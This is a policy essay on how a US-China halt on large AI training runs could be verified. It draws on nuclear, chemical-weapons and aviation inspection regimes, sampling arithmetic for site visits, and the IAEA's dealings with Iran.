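A state under inspection normally has some right to refuse individual inspectors. The IAEA needs a state's consent to each inspector it assigns there, and its board can take up repeated refusals that impede inspections. The board's review is a weak check on refusals. In September 2023 Iran withdrew its acceptance of several inspectors, and the agency's head said Iran had removed about a third of the most experienced group working there. The Chemical Weapons Convention has a better rule, which lets a state reject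 an inspector in advance but not remove anyone from an inspection team after receiving notice of the inspection.

An AI halt agreement could include that rule but limit the number of refusals, because otherwise the US government could reject everyone who understood how large training runs work. If each government nominated 60 inspectors and the other could reject 15 without giving a reason, each could exclude suspected spies but would still have to admit 45 inspectors.

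A multilateral team would reduce the need for Chinese experts to inspect American data centres. Coe and Vaynman write that a third party could in theory avoid the trade-off altogether by reporting only whether a state is complying. But both states have to trust it to report a breach and to keep everything else from their rival's spies, and UNSCOM shows how that can fail. A multilateral body would also face the usual difficulty of finding experts with no ties to the companies.

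Daley describes a technical secretariat, jointly governed by the United States and China, that would receive narrowly defined records and request closer inspection if the records looked wrong. Mixed teams could do those inspections, with an American, a Chinese and a third-country expert signing the same findings. The host country could watch the whole team. All three experts would have to agree to a false report, but one of them might also block an accurate report by refusing to sign it.

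### Limiting what the inspectors see

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a state inspected on suspicion of a violation can limit what inspectors see, which is called managed access. It can remove sensitive papers, cover equipment, log off computers and let inspectors choose a few rooms at random instead of entering them all. In return, it must make every reasonable effort to show in some other way that what it has hidden is not a weapon.

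Some of these measures would suit a data centre. The US company could cover labels and wiring that showed which customer used a rack, and let inspectors choose ten racks out of a hundred to inspect. Logging off the computers would defeat the purpose, because the evidence of training is on them. Instead, the company's own engineer could search the records for the inspector, typing in the inspector's questions and removing customers' names from the answers. Both sides would need to agree beforehand on what the engineer may remove.

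Equipment can replace some inspectors, but each side will worry about who built it. A US-made sensor in China might transmit secrets, while a Chinese-made one might always report that all is well. Between 1996 and 2002, the United States, Russia and the IAEA worked on machines to measure plutonium in a closed container and show only a green or red light. Governments never put them into routine use.

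Joint construction can help. Suppose engineers from both countries build 20 identical boxes, and the inspecting side takes apart ten of them, chosen at random, before the others go into service. If the host had rigged two boxes, the inspectors would have about a 76% chance of finding at least one. The host could also take apart a random sample to search for hidden transmitters. Agreeing on a design takes time, as does building and checking the boxes. Daley cites an international group of scientists that spent two decades developing and testing methods later used in the system for verifying the nuclear test ban. For AI, he proposes short rounds of joint testing, which could start unofficially before any treaty.

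Checks that return only yes or no would expose the least. Dong Ting, a researcher at Tsinghua University in Beijing, favours cryptography that can prove something happened while revealing nothing about a model's weights or data (Dong, in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*). *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* similarly argues for "structured transparency", in which the parties agree on a few narrow claims that outsiders can check, and they withhold everything else.

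A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit of information, and 2 terabytes of weights contain 16 trillion bits, so leaking them at one answer a second would take about 500,000 years. Far fewer bits can reveal a military secret. If the check ran every hour and showed whether a hall was doing only civilian work, a month of answers would show when military activity had surged. The check should therefore run less often and cover larger groups of chips.

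Daley wants the inspected side to be able to confirm what a system collected, kept and passed on, a property he calls filterability. He says researchers have shown how to measure and reduce leaks in six limited tasks, but nobody has shown that a whole inspection system could do this against a hostile state. Automatic checks can also wrongly answer "no", and people would still have to investigate these false alarms. If 100 devices each ran one check a day and gave a false alarm once in a thousand checks, there would be about 36 to investigate each year.

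In a paper published by the Safe AI Forum in November 2026, Shih and colleagues treat oversight, proof and infrastructure as complementary. The table gives an example of each and compares what a rival might learn from it.

| Approach | Example | What a rival might learn | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Inspectors read logs and question staff | Methods, layout of sites, names of experts | Depends on the inspectors' honesty |
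| Proof | Cryptography shows that a permitted model wrote an answer | Little beyond the claim itself | Does not cover the chip's other work |
| Infrastructure | Sensors measure power or network traffic | How much computing is in use, and when | The host may tamper with the equipment |

Combining inspectors with automatic checks could keep people away from the most sensitive places. At the US company, inspectors could visit the halls where all the chips are off, while sensors and proofs covered the halls still serving customers. People would enter a working hall only if the automatic checks found a problem. Shih and colleagues also discuss how the two countries could research verification that both would trust. This research may be the best place to start, because engineers can test verification equipment on ordinary chips without giving anyone access to a frontier company.

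### Is inspection worth the risk?

If AI Frontiers is right that states can already steal AI companies' secrets easily, inspections would reveal little that a rival couldn't get anyway. On publishing information, *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* argues more narrowly that most frontier companies in both countries probably already understand the industry's general technical measures.

The argument works for general methods, which spread quickly as engineers change jobs. It's weaker for the newest model's weights, since a state that could steal them with effort might do so more easily with an inspector's help. It hardly applies to military work, because leaks from the company are little evidence of what a rival knows about the Pentagon's plans. So a company whose methods had already leaked could still lose a great deal from a badly run inspection.

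In *Regulating AI Development*, a paper for the Hoover Institution, the physicist Koonin (2026) doubts that inspection could work at all. One of its headings is "No IAEA for AI". Koonin argues that inspectors can find and measure the large plants and rare materials needed for nuclear weapons, whereas AI needs chips that anyone can buy and knowledge that is already published, and a finished model can be sent anywhere almost instantly. Training a 70-billion-parameter model on rented computers, Koonin says, looks just like forecasting the weather. Democracies would therefore obey a treaty visibly, while authoritarian states could treat it as optional. AI's benefits in fields such as medicine would also create pressure to abandon the limits.

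Koonin is right that inspectors can't track copies of a model or find every small training run. By a standard rule of thumb, training a 70-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion words or pieces of words takes about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a sixteenth of a 10²⁶ run. But the largest runs need tens of thousands of chips and a matching power supply, and inspectors inside a building can learn things that nobody could detect from outside. Harack and colleagues are much more hopeful than Koonin. They conclude that even on pessimistic assumptions, states could verify rules on AI work in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. On that evidence, Koonin's argument counts most against a halt with a low FLOP limit.

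The difference between open and closed countries can also be a reason for inspections. During the Cold War, the United States believed that its openness put it at a disadvantage, so it wanted inspections and the Soviet Union resisted them. If Chinese compliance is harder to observe from outside, Washington has more to gain from inspections.

Many Chinese commentators distrust the purpose of a slowdown. In September, Global Times' *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (2026) described the American executives' appeals as an attempt to keep their market dominance. Zhang Xiaorong, director of a Beijing technology research institute, told the state-run newspaper that the leaders wanted to turn a temporary advantage into lasting barriers. Others pointed out that Amodei had called for continued limits on chip sales to China, and that Anthropic was buying enormous amounts of computing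 power while asking everyone to slow down.

The suspicion has some basis. Amodei does want democracies to stay ahead, and a halt on all sides would preserve the American lead for as long as it lasted. Chinese officials could see inspections as a way for the US to learn how close China had come. But the safety risks could still be real, and a halt would also stop US companies from pulling further ahead. Daley suggests that a trailing country may welcome monitoring for the warning it provides, while a leading country that expects a decisive advantage has less reason to take part. Washington could make an offer more believable by letting Chinese inspectors into an American company first.

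### Where the US-China talks stand

The United States and China have begun to talk about AI risks, but their public statements don't mention inspecting each other's companies or stopping training. The talks grew out of the May 2026 summit in Beijing. China announced them as a formal result of the summit, while the United States at first issued no matching statement, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*.

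The first US-China AI dialogue took place in September, as part of trade talks in the United States (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). During President Xi Jinping's state visit later that month, the two sides agreed to establish a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents, with the next round due in November (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue*, 2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that he also expected them to share methods for testing advanced models (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Neither side has said publicly who will staff the incident channel or what should happen after an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026).

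Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for coordination on AI security risks, while Trump opposed global rules that might constrain the technology, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Bessent said afterwards that the two leaders had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). That same week, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

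On 24 November, the Caixin opinion article *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the next round of the dialogue as due that month. By early December, there was no public report that the round had taken place. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

Even these modest talks involve the trade-off. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reported that in July former US officials recommended the talks partly because they would give Washington insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. A Chinese official who read that would have a reason to say less in the talks.

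## Combining a national regulator with an international check

A government that distrusts foreign inspectors may still let them do part of the verification if its own regulator does the rest. Most treaties on dangerous materials divide the work this way. They differ mainly in how much the international body measures for itself instead of trusting the national regulator.

### Nuclear accounts and regional inspectors

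Under the IAEA's standard safeguards agreement, each state keeps its own accounts of nuclear material. Plant operators report to a national office, which passes the figures to the IAEA, and the agency's inspectors then take their own measurements. The agency must make full use of the national system and avoid unnecessary duplication. It can inspect less often where the national office is competent and independent of the operators, but it must still reach its own conclusion. Checking whether a state has listed all its plants is harder, and Iraq exploited that weakness before 1991.

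The European Union also has a regional inspectorate, run by the European Commission. Under the Euratom treaty, in force since 1958, civil nuclear plants report to the Commission, which has its own inspectors and can penalise a plant directly. The IAEA gets its figures for these plants from the Commission. A German operator that wanted to hide uranium would have to deceive officials who don't answer to Germany alone. But when states were negotiating the Non-Proliferation Treaty in the 1960s, the Soviet Union objected that Euratom amounted to self-inspection by a group of American allies. The IAEA therefore kept the right to make its own checks.

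Argentina and Brazil have an arrangement closer to what the United States and China might need. Both had developed uranium enrichment in secret, and each worried about what the other was doing. In 1991 they set up a joint agency, ABACC, which borrows inspectors from each country's nuclear authority to inspect the other country's plants. The two governments then signed an agreement with ABACC and the IAEA that lets the IAEA inspect too.

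Rivals have a good reason to inspect each other carefully, but they could agree to overlook each other's breaches. Other countries would have no way to know, which is one reason to keep the IAEA involved. An AI halt checked only by American and Chinese inspectors would have the same weakness, because neither government would report the other if both decided to restart training quietly.

### Chemical plants and airlines

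Every member of the Chemical Weapons Convention must name a national authority. This authority finds the companies that handle the listed chemicals, sends their declarations to the OPCW and arranges for inspectors to visit. The OPCW decides which plants to inspect. Before the pandemic it made about 240 industry inspections a year among roughly 5,000 plants. At that rate, visiting every plant once would have taken about 20 years, though the OPCW visits the riskiest plants more often.

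The OPCW has to trust the national authority to find every company that should declare. It can partly check this, because for some chemicals both the exporting and the importing country report the trade. The two figures often disagree, usually because of mistakes rather than secret weapons work. AI chips have serial numbers, so a mismatch would be easier to trace.

Aviation relies more on national regulators. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, sets safety standards and audits the governments responsible for applying them. It examines a country's laws, licensing and handling of safety problems, but leaves oversight of airlines to the national regulator. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) explains how other countries enforce these standards. The FAA, the US aviation regulator, assesses foreign regulators against them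 and can restrict a country's airlines if its regulator falls short. From 2021 to 2023, it let Mexican airlines keep their existing US flights but not add new ones.

Such an audit can also lead to help. After ICAO audited Kyrgyzstan in 2016, its staff and experts from four countries trained Kyrgyz officials on site until the country had resolved a serious safety concern.

ICAO has to trust that a regulator able to find a fault will look for it and report it. This usually works because governments don't want their own planes to crash. But in 2017, ten years after scoring well in an ICAO audit, the FAA approved the 737 MAX without understanding its new software. The audit had tested whether the United States had a competent system, so it was weak evidence about any one aircraft. In a training halt, a government might also gain from a breach, so it could tell a competent regulator not to look.

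### China's nuclear regulators

An AI agreement could not assume that China's regulator would be independent of the government and the Communist Party. In China's civil nuclear industry, the National Nuclear Safety Administration, which licenses and inspects power plants, belongs to the environment ministry. The China Atomic Energy Authority, which handles nuclear accounts and relations with the IAEA, is part of the government's industrial administration. Neither could openly defy the leadership, but the industry shows that outside checks can still be useful.

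At China's invitation, the IAEA sent international teams to review the country's nuclear safety regulation in 2010 and 2016. The teams could judge whether the regulator had enough trained staff, clear rules and access to the plants without first deciding whether it was politically independent. The IAEA also inspects nuclear material in China under an agreement in force since 1989.

China's inspection arrangement with the IAEA is only limited evidence that inspectors could verify an AI halt. China is a recognised nuclear weapons state, so it has never promised the IAEA that it won't make bombs. It offers a list of civil plants, and the agency chooses a few of them to inspect. The arrangement shows that Chinese officials can work with foreign inspectors for decades, but it doesn't test whether inspectors would catch the government breaking a promise it badly wanted to break.

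Foreign inspectors might also help Beijing control its own officials. During a campaign against air pollution that began in 2013, local governments in Hebei and Shandong protected their factories by under-reporting emissions and disabling monitors. This changed when the central government sent its own inspection teams. A city that hosts a leading AI company might protect it in the same way, and the central government might not know. Foreign inspectors who reported only to the local regulator would probably achieve very little.

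### Certifying the regulator

Trager and colleagues propose adapting the aviation model to AI. An International AI Organization would certify countries rather than companies. Each government would license large training runs, the companies that carry them out and the data centres they use. The organisation would then assess whether the country had adopted the agreed rules and could enforce them.

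Certified countries would refuse to import products made with AI from uncertified ones, and could refuse to sell them chips. To keep its own certificate, a country would have to write these restrictions into its law, so a government that wanted to spare an offender would have to change the law first. This is a clever answer to the usual problem of each country waiting for another to impose sanctions. However, Trager and colleagues acknowledge that if a major market left, others might weaken their rules too.

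During a halt, the US regulator would inspect the US company, and the international organisation would inspect the US regulator. Foreigners would therefore see few of the company's secrets, which is the main attraction for a country with leading AI companies. Smaller countries could ask the organisation to inspect companies for them, since building a skilled regulator is expensive.

The design was meant for civilian AI regulation in general and would need changes to verify a halt. It doesn't cover AI that a state builds for its military or intelligence services. It also gives China only an opinion about whether the US regulator is good at its job. That would reduce China's worry that the company was deceiving the US government, but not its worry that the government was involved in the deception.

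The organisation could learn more by testing results as well as laws. The Financial Action Task Force, which sets rules against money laundering, already does this by rating countries on 11 outcomes. During a halt, auditors could pick a data centre that the US regulator had cleared the previous month and ask to see the logs, the serial numbers and the names of the people who checked them. The organisation could also track chips, as Trager and colleagues suggest, so that it did not depend entirely on the regulator's list.

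### Two governments in the same building

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would give foreign inspectors much more access. It would ban new training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. A run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP could start only after American and Chinese inspectors at the site had both approved it in writing. The inspectors could read the training code but could not remove data or storage devices.

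National authorities would do much of the early work. Each state would have 120 days to find every cluster more powerful than 16 H100 accelerators and move it to a declared site. Domestic officials would use their legal powers to find the chips, and foreign inspectors would accompany them and check the inventories. States would then update their registers at least every 90 days.

A register cannot enforce such a low limit. At the speed assumed earlier, the US company's 40,000 running accelerators could perform 10²⁴ FLOP in about 17 hours. The draft therefore relies on continuous checks at each site and would require operators to switch off any chips whose use inspectors could not verify.

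A technical body would coordinate the inspections under an executive council, which at first would consist only of the United States and China. Either country could veto the technical body's decisions. The two would also verify compliance in parallel, so if the United States vetoed an unwelcome decision, China would still have what its own inspectors had seen.

The veto matters more for access. The council would approve challenge inspections, which are searches requested because of a suspicion, and its proactive decisions would need both members' agreement. Negotiators would have to make sure this rule did not let the United States block a search of an American site. The draft also allows foreigners less physical access to sites important to national security, where a government might most want to hide a training run.

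Countries outside the council would depend heavily on what Washington and Beijing chose to share. Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, is especially difficult to include because China claims the island as its territory. The draft suggests copying the nuclear arrangement, in which the IAEA inspects Taiwan through an agreement that includes the United States, even though Taiwan does not belong to the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

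### Stopping the run before the audit

In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues propose a "Compute Pause Button", a set of controls that would stop large training runs by limiting access to chips. They compare it with income tax. An employer withholds tax before paying a worker, and the tax office may audit the accounts later. Similarly, chips could stop working after a set number of operations or without a current licence. Auditors would later review computing logs and chip sales to find anyone who had evaded the controls.

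This framework divides the work into setting rules, enforcing them and verifying compliance. Either a national or an international body could do each task, and that choice would decide whether China believed the result. If the US regulator both issued and audited the licences, China would have only American assurances. Licensing a chip could instead require approval from both countries. That would give China real control, but would also let it shut down an American company's commercial services during an unrelated dispute. It might be safer for the national regulator to issue licences and foreign auditors to check a sample.

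Al Ramiah and colleagues accept that some of the controls are not ready, particularly those that require hardware changes. A halt ordered today would have to rely more on the audits.

### The institutions in Plan A

The AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2040 Plan A* recommends a deal between the United States and China to slow AI development. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), summarizing an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the scenario, explain that each country would regulate its own companies, with no single global regulator. All the parties could verify what was happening in the other countries.

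In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), written by a contributor to the scenario, American and Chinese auditors would work at chip factories to make sure every new chip went to a licensed data centre, called a "whitesite". Existing chips would move to whitesites too. Each country could send auditors to the other's sites to confirm that monitoring devices were in place and that nobody had tampered with them. The devices would take one or two years to prepare. Companies would also have to publish nearly everything about their AI research, so that people other than inspectors could look for dangerous work.

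The AI Futures Project estimates that the two governments could locate 98.5% of existing chips, and that a secret project using the rest would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. Verifying a training halt is a stricter test. If a country had the equivalent of a million H100s and hid 1.5% of them, those 15,000 could complete a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about six months.

Supporters describe the deal as "trustless", meaning that it would work even if each side expected the other to cheat. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects that the parties would still have to trust the initial declarations, the monitoring hardware, the inspectors and the bodies that settle disputes. "Trustless" is therefore inaccurate, but China would need much less trust if it had its own auditors in the factories and data centres than if it relied on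 a report from the US government.

| Design | Who would check the US company | What China could see for itself |
|---|---|---|
| Certification of countries | The US regulator | Little inside the company; mainly an outside opinion of the regulator |
| Draft treaty of 2025 | US authorities, with American and Chinese inspectors on site | Chips, training code and how the chips are used |
| Compute Pause Button | Depends on who issues licences and does the audits | Depends on whether its auditors take part |
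| Plan A | The US regulator, with Chinese auditors at the data centres | Chip production, monitoring devices and published research |

If China has to be convinced that a halt is real, the draft treaty and Plan A are better starting points than certification. Certification is better suited to the many countries that have a few data centres and no frontier developer.

### How many sites to revisit

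An outside body rarely has enough staff to repeat everything a national regulator does. Suppose the US regulator inspects 100 data centres and clears them all, but two are secretly training models. International inspectors then check 20 of the 100, chosen at random.

The chance that they miss one particular bad site is 80 in 100. If they have missed it, the chance that they also miss the other is 79 in 99. The chance that they visit at least one of the two is therefore:

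1 − (80/100 × 79/99) ≈ 36%

With 50 visits, the chance rises to about 75%. Reaching 95% would take 78 visits, so the inspectors would repeat most of the regulator's work.

Choosing sites more carefully can help more than adding visits. Suppose a forbidden run needs at least 10,000 accelerators in one place, and only 25 of the 100 sites have that many. If the inspectors visit 20 of those 25, they have about a 97% chance of reaching at least one of the two bad sites. But a company that knew their method could avoid detection by spreading its training over several smaller sites. The inspectors should therefore keep some visits for small sites, even though this lowers their chance of catching a run at a large one.

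| Sites visited | Where the two breaches are | Chance of visiting at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 20 of 100 at random | Anywhere | 36% |
| 50 of 100 at random | Anywhere | 75% |
| 20 of the 25 largest | Both at large sites | 97% |
| 20 of the 25 largest | Both at small sites | 0% |
| 15 of the 25 largest and 5 of the other 75 | Both at large sites | 85% |
| 15 of the 25 largest and 5 of the other 75 | Both at small sites | 13% |

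These figures assume that inspectors recognise every breach they visit. If they recognised a breach only 70% of the time, 20 random visits would have about a 26% chance of detecting one.

Random visits are much better at exposing a careless regulator than a corrupt one. Twenty visits would have about a 90% chance of reaching at least one of ten breaches that a careless regulator had missed, but only a 20% chance of reaching a single site that a corrupt regulator was protecting. A government that wanted to break the halt would probably choose one or two sites, so a clean result from a small random sample should not reassure China very much.

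An international check should still reassure China somewhat. In the earlier example, China still put the chance of a breach at about 5.8% after a clean report from the US regulator. If any breach would be at two of the 100 declared sites, a clean result from 20 random visits would lower that chance to about 3.8%, and 50 clean visits would lower it to about 1.5%. If the US government was training at a site missing from the list, China would learn nothing about it from the visits.

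The inspectors have to choose the sites themselves, keep their choice secret from the US regulator until the last moment, and be free to return to a site they have just visited.

### Where combined systems fail

Two inspection bodies can waste effort by doing the same job. For years, IAEA and Euratom inspectors duplicated much of each other's work at European plants. In 1992 they agreed to share equipment and divide tasks under a rule of "one job, one person", but each still reached its own conclusions.

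An AI halt could use a similar rule for routine work such as counting chips already under seal. But sharing carries a risk, because if both bodies read the same power meter and the company has tampered with it, both will be wrong. The US regulator and the international inspectors could share a building plan and a list of serial numbers, but each should have its own way of measuring what the running chips are doing. They should also decide in writing who checks each site, because otherwise each may assume the other has done it.

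The two bodies may also disagree. Suppose the US regulator accepts an American company's claim that 4,000 accelerators were under repair for a month, while the inspectors think the company was using them to train a model. If the regulator's view automatically prevailed, the inspectors would add nothing, but if the inspectors' view did, the company could be punished on evidence it had no chance to challenge in an American court.

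An agreement can avoid this by giving the two findings different uses. A US court would use the regulator's finding to decide whether to punish the company, while the other member states would use the inspectors' finding to decide whether the halt was still working. The regulator should not be able to edit or delay the inspectors' report. The member states should receive both findings, along with the evidence on which they differ.

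The most misleading failure occurs when an international body only repeats national data. The Montreal Protocol's secretariat collects figures from governments but has no inspectors, so its tables showed almost no CFC-11 production in China while factories there were using the gas. A reader could easily have mistaken a UN table for an independent check. Readers could make the same mistake if an AI inspectorate copied the US regulator's chip register into its own report and announced that everything matched.

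An international inspectorate could end up copying the national regulators' lists, so it should state how much it checked directly. "We saw 12,000 accelerators and took the other 88,000 from the US register" is much more useful to China than "All 100,000 accelerators are accounted for." The governments could also test the inspectorate by agreeing to leave a few real clusters off their national lists, without telling the inspectors which ones. If the inspectors reported that the lists were complete, the governments would know that the inspectors were only copying them.

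## From a suspected breach to a finding in time to matter

Suppose a technician at the US company finds 10,000 accelerators running in a leased warehouse that isn't on anyone's list, and suspects they are training a model. The technician could tell the US regulator, and a Chinese satellite might also detect heat from the building. Each warning would start a different procedure, and the chips would keep running until someone with authority entered the warehouse.

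### The route at home

A US regulator doesn't need proof to open an investigation, so it could act the day the technician called. The technician would take a bigger risk by calling. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* lists a ban on retaliating against whistleblowers among the main provisions of the recent state AI bills. However, California's version mainly covers staff whose job is to manage serious risks, so a technician might have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law. California also makes large developers run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it, but the warehouse could have performed 10²⁵ FLOP by the first update.

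The regulator's first step is to order the company to keep its records. In October 2001, staff at the accounting firm Arthur Andersen began shredding papers about their client Enron after the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) had started questioning Enron. They stopped on 9 November, the day after the SEC served Andersen with a subpoena. The regulator should therefore deliver the preservation order no later than its first question. Investigators can also, without a judge's approval, tell a cloud provider to keep a customer's stored records for 90 days.

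Prosecutors need a warrant to search the warehouse for evidence of a crime. A judge can approve one by telephone if there is a fair probability that the evidence is there. The technician's first-hand account and an electricity bill might be enough. A judge can also order the company to stop training for up to 14 days without first hearing its side.

Punishment takes far longer. Volkswagen pleaded guilty 18 months after admitting that it had cheated on emissions tests. A jury convicted Andersen in June 2002, but the Supreme Court overturned the verdict three years later, after the firm had collapsed.

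| Step | Who decides | Standard | Who can block it | Likely time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preservation order | The regulator | Relevant to a lawful inquiry | A court, if the company challenges it | Same day |
| Search | A judge, if prosecutors ask | Probable cause | The judge or the Justice Department | Hours to days |
| Temporary order to stop | A judge, if government lawyers ask | Immediate and irreparable harm | The judge or the Justice Department | Days |
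| Conviction | A jury | Beyond reasonable doubt | Prosecutors, by not bringing charges | One year or more |

The domestic route can therefore stop a run within days, on much weaker evidence than a conviction requires. But the Justice Department answers to the president and can block every step after the first. If the government were running the warehouse, the technician's call would probably achieve nothing, and prosecutors might charge the technician with revealing secrets.

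### The route abroad

China's route would start with national technical means, a state's own intelligence tools. The intelligence agency and its government decide whether to share their findings, and no rule sets how sure they must be. They may wait because sharing a tip can reveal its source. In September 2009 the United States, Britain and France disclosed that Iran was building a secret enrichment plant at Fordow. US officials said they had known about the site for years. Iran had sent the IAEA a letter about the plant a few days before the announcement, and inspectors first entered about five weeks after that letter.

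After receiving a tip, a state or inspectorate normally asks the suspected state for an explanation and then requests a search. The IAEA calls such a search a special inspection, and the Chemical Weapons Convention calls it a challenge inspection. The 2025 draft treaty on AI borrows from both systems.

| | IAEA safeguards | Chemical Weapons Convention | Draft AI treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to explain | No fixed limit | 10 days | 36 hours to acknowledge the request, 5 days to explain |
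| Who can start a search | The agency's head; the board can declare it urgent | Any member | The United States and China, acting together |
| Evidence needed | The state's explanations are inadequate | A concern about a breach that is not frivolous | Credible information |
| Who can block it | The suspected state, by refusing entry | Three-quarters of the executive council, within 12 hours | The United States or China |
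| Time until entry | No fixed limit | About 5 days after notice | 24 hours after the decision |

Any state can keep inspectors out, whatever the treaty requires. The members can then vote on whether the state has broken its obligations and refer it to the UN Security Council. No written standard of proof binds them, so governments weigh their alliances along with the evidence.

Even a quick referral may achieve little. The IAEA's head asked for a special inspection in North Korea on 9 February 1993, and the agency's board reported the country to the UN Security Council 51 days later. In May the Security Council called on North Korea to cooperate, but it imposed no sanctions, and inspectors did not get the access they wanted.

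An AI halt would have a more basic problem because the United States and China, as permanent members of the Security Council, could each veto sanctions against themselves. A referral to the Council could help against a third country that both wanted to stop, but it would be almost useless to China in the case of the American warehouse.

### Iran from 2002 to 2006

The IAEA's dealings with Iran show how long this route can take when a state resists. In August 2002 an exiled opposition group, the National Council of Resistance of Iran, revealed two undeclared nuclear sites, including a large enrichment plant under construction at Natanz. The IAEA's head visited Natanz in February 2003. Iran then didn't let inspectors take samples at a workshop in Tehran until August, after it had refitted the building. The samples still contained traces of enriched uranium. In November 2003, 15 months after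 the disclosure, the IAEA reported that Iran had hidden enrichment work for 18 years.

That report could have justified an immediate referral, but the board held back while Britain, France and Germany negotiated with Iran, which had agreed to suspend enrichment. The board found Iran in non-compliance in September 2005, after Iran had restarted some of the work, and voted to report it to the Security Council in February 2006, three and a half years after the disclosure. The council demanded that Iran stop enrichment and, when Iran did not, imposed sanctions that December.

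Most of the delay after November 2003 was a diplomatic choice, and it secured a suspension that had some value. Negotiators on an AI halt could accept a delay in exchange for a suspension only if inspectors could confirm that the suspected training run had stopped during the talks, because otherwise the delay would give the run time to finish.

### Iran since June 2025

The sanctions on Iran were suspended under a 2015 nuclear deal when a new dispute began. In 2019 and 2020, inspectors found uranium traces at sites Iran had not declared. The IAEA's board again found Iran in non-compliance on 12 June 2025, according to The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UNSC*. Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites the next day, according to Geo News' *IAEA escalates Iran nuclear dispute with first Security Council referral* (2026), and the United States joined later that month.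 Israel had been preparing for months, so the vote probably did not cause the attack.

Iran has not let inspectors into the bombed sites since the strikes. Before the strikes, the IAEA had recorded 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60%, a short technical step from weapons grade. Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026) reports that the agency's guidelines call for checking such material every month, but that it has been unable to do so for nearly 18 months. The agency also doesn't know the exact location of an enrichment plant near Isfahan that Iran told it about in June 2025. Inspectors were due to visit the plant on the day the bombing began.

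On 9 September 2026 the board reported Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years, citing Iran's failure to cooperate with the investigation into the uranium traces (ABC News, *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council*, 2026). The vote was 23 to 3, with Russia, China and Niger opposed and eight states abstaining (Arms Control Association, *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council*, 2026). The council discussed the matter on 27 October, almost seven weeks later. Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026) describes the referral as largely symbolic because Russia and China can veto sanctions.

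*West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that, by mid-November, the only inspections of the previous quarter had been at the undamaged Bushehr power plant. Western governments told the IAEA's board that no technical obstacle kept inspectors out of the bombed sites. Earlier that month, Iran had told the IAEA that it could not discuss monitoring while the US president was threatening further attacks.

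Failing to cooperate was itself a breach, so the board did not have to prove that Iran was building a bomb. An AI agreement should have the same rule. If the US government kept inspectors out of the warehouse, China should be able to get a finding of non-compliance without proving what the chips were doing.

The strikes on Iran also show a risk in the draft AI treaty, which would let members sabotage or bomb illegal computing hardware as a last resort. The strikes badly damaged Iran's known enrichment plants but ended the inspections that had kept track of its uranium. After an attack on a data centre, inspectors might similarly lose track of the surviving chips and any copies of the model.

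### Why nobody has held a challenge inspection

The Chemical Weapons Convention has the strongest right of search of any global arms treaty. Any member can demand a search, called a challenge inspection, of any site in another member state, and the executive council can stop it only by a three-quarters vote. But no state has used this right since the convention took effect in 1997. The United States has formally accused Russia, Iran and Syria of breaking the convention, but has not requested a challenge inspection in any of them.

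Diplomats and scholars offer several reasons why no challenge inspection has taken place. The accuser might have to reveal how it learned about the site. A guilty state could claim to have been cleared if inspectors found nothing, perhaps because the material was already gone. The accused state might also demand a search in return. Many governments prefer to ask questions privately, and in Syria they could use special investigation teams instead. Each year without a challenge inspection also makes the first one look more like a grave accusation.

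Some of these reasons would be weaker in an AI halt. Moving 10,000 accelerators takes many lorries, and the empty warehouse would still look suspicious if it had heavy new power cables. But states would be more afraid of being searched in return, because the United States and China would both have frontier companies and military data centres to protect. Negotiators should therefore not rely on a right of search that a state can use only by making a public accusation.

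### How quickly inspectors must find a breach

Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) say in *Verification methods for international AI agreements* that verification should ideally give "early and reliable" warning, by which they mean warning before the cheating state has gained a meaningful advantage. The IAEA quantifies this idea.

It starts with the "significant quantity", roughly enough material for one bomb. This is 8 kg of plutonium, 25 kg of uranium-235 (the isotope that matters for weapons) in highly enriched uranium, or 75 kg of uranium-235 in less enriched uranium. If all of Iran's 440.9 kg of uranium was enriched to 60%, it contained about 265 kg of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities.

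The agency then estimates the conversion time, which is how long a state would need to turn the material into bomb parts. Separated plutonium would take days or weeks, plutonium still in used fuel one to three months, and low-enriched uranium up to about a year. The agency's detection goals therefore range from one month to one year, with three months for used fuel. Even the one-month goal is a compromise, because a state that already had plutonium metal might need only seven to ten days.

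In an AI halt, the significant quantity would be the number of operations that the halt forbids. The conversion time would be:

time = forbidden FLOP / (number of accelerators × FLOP per second each)

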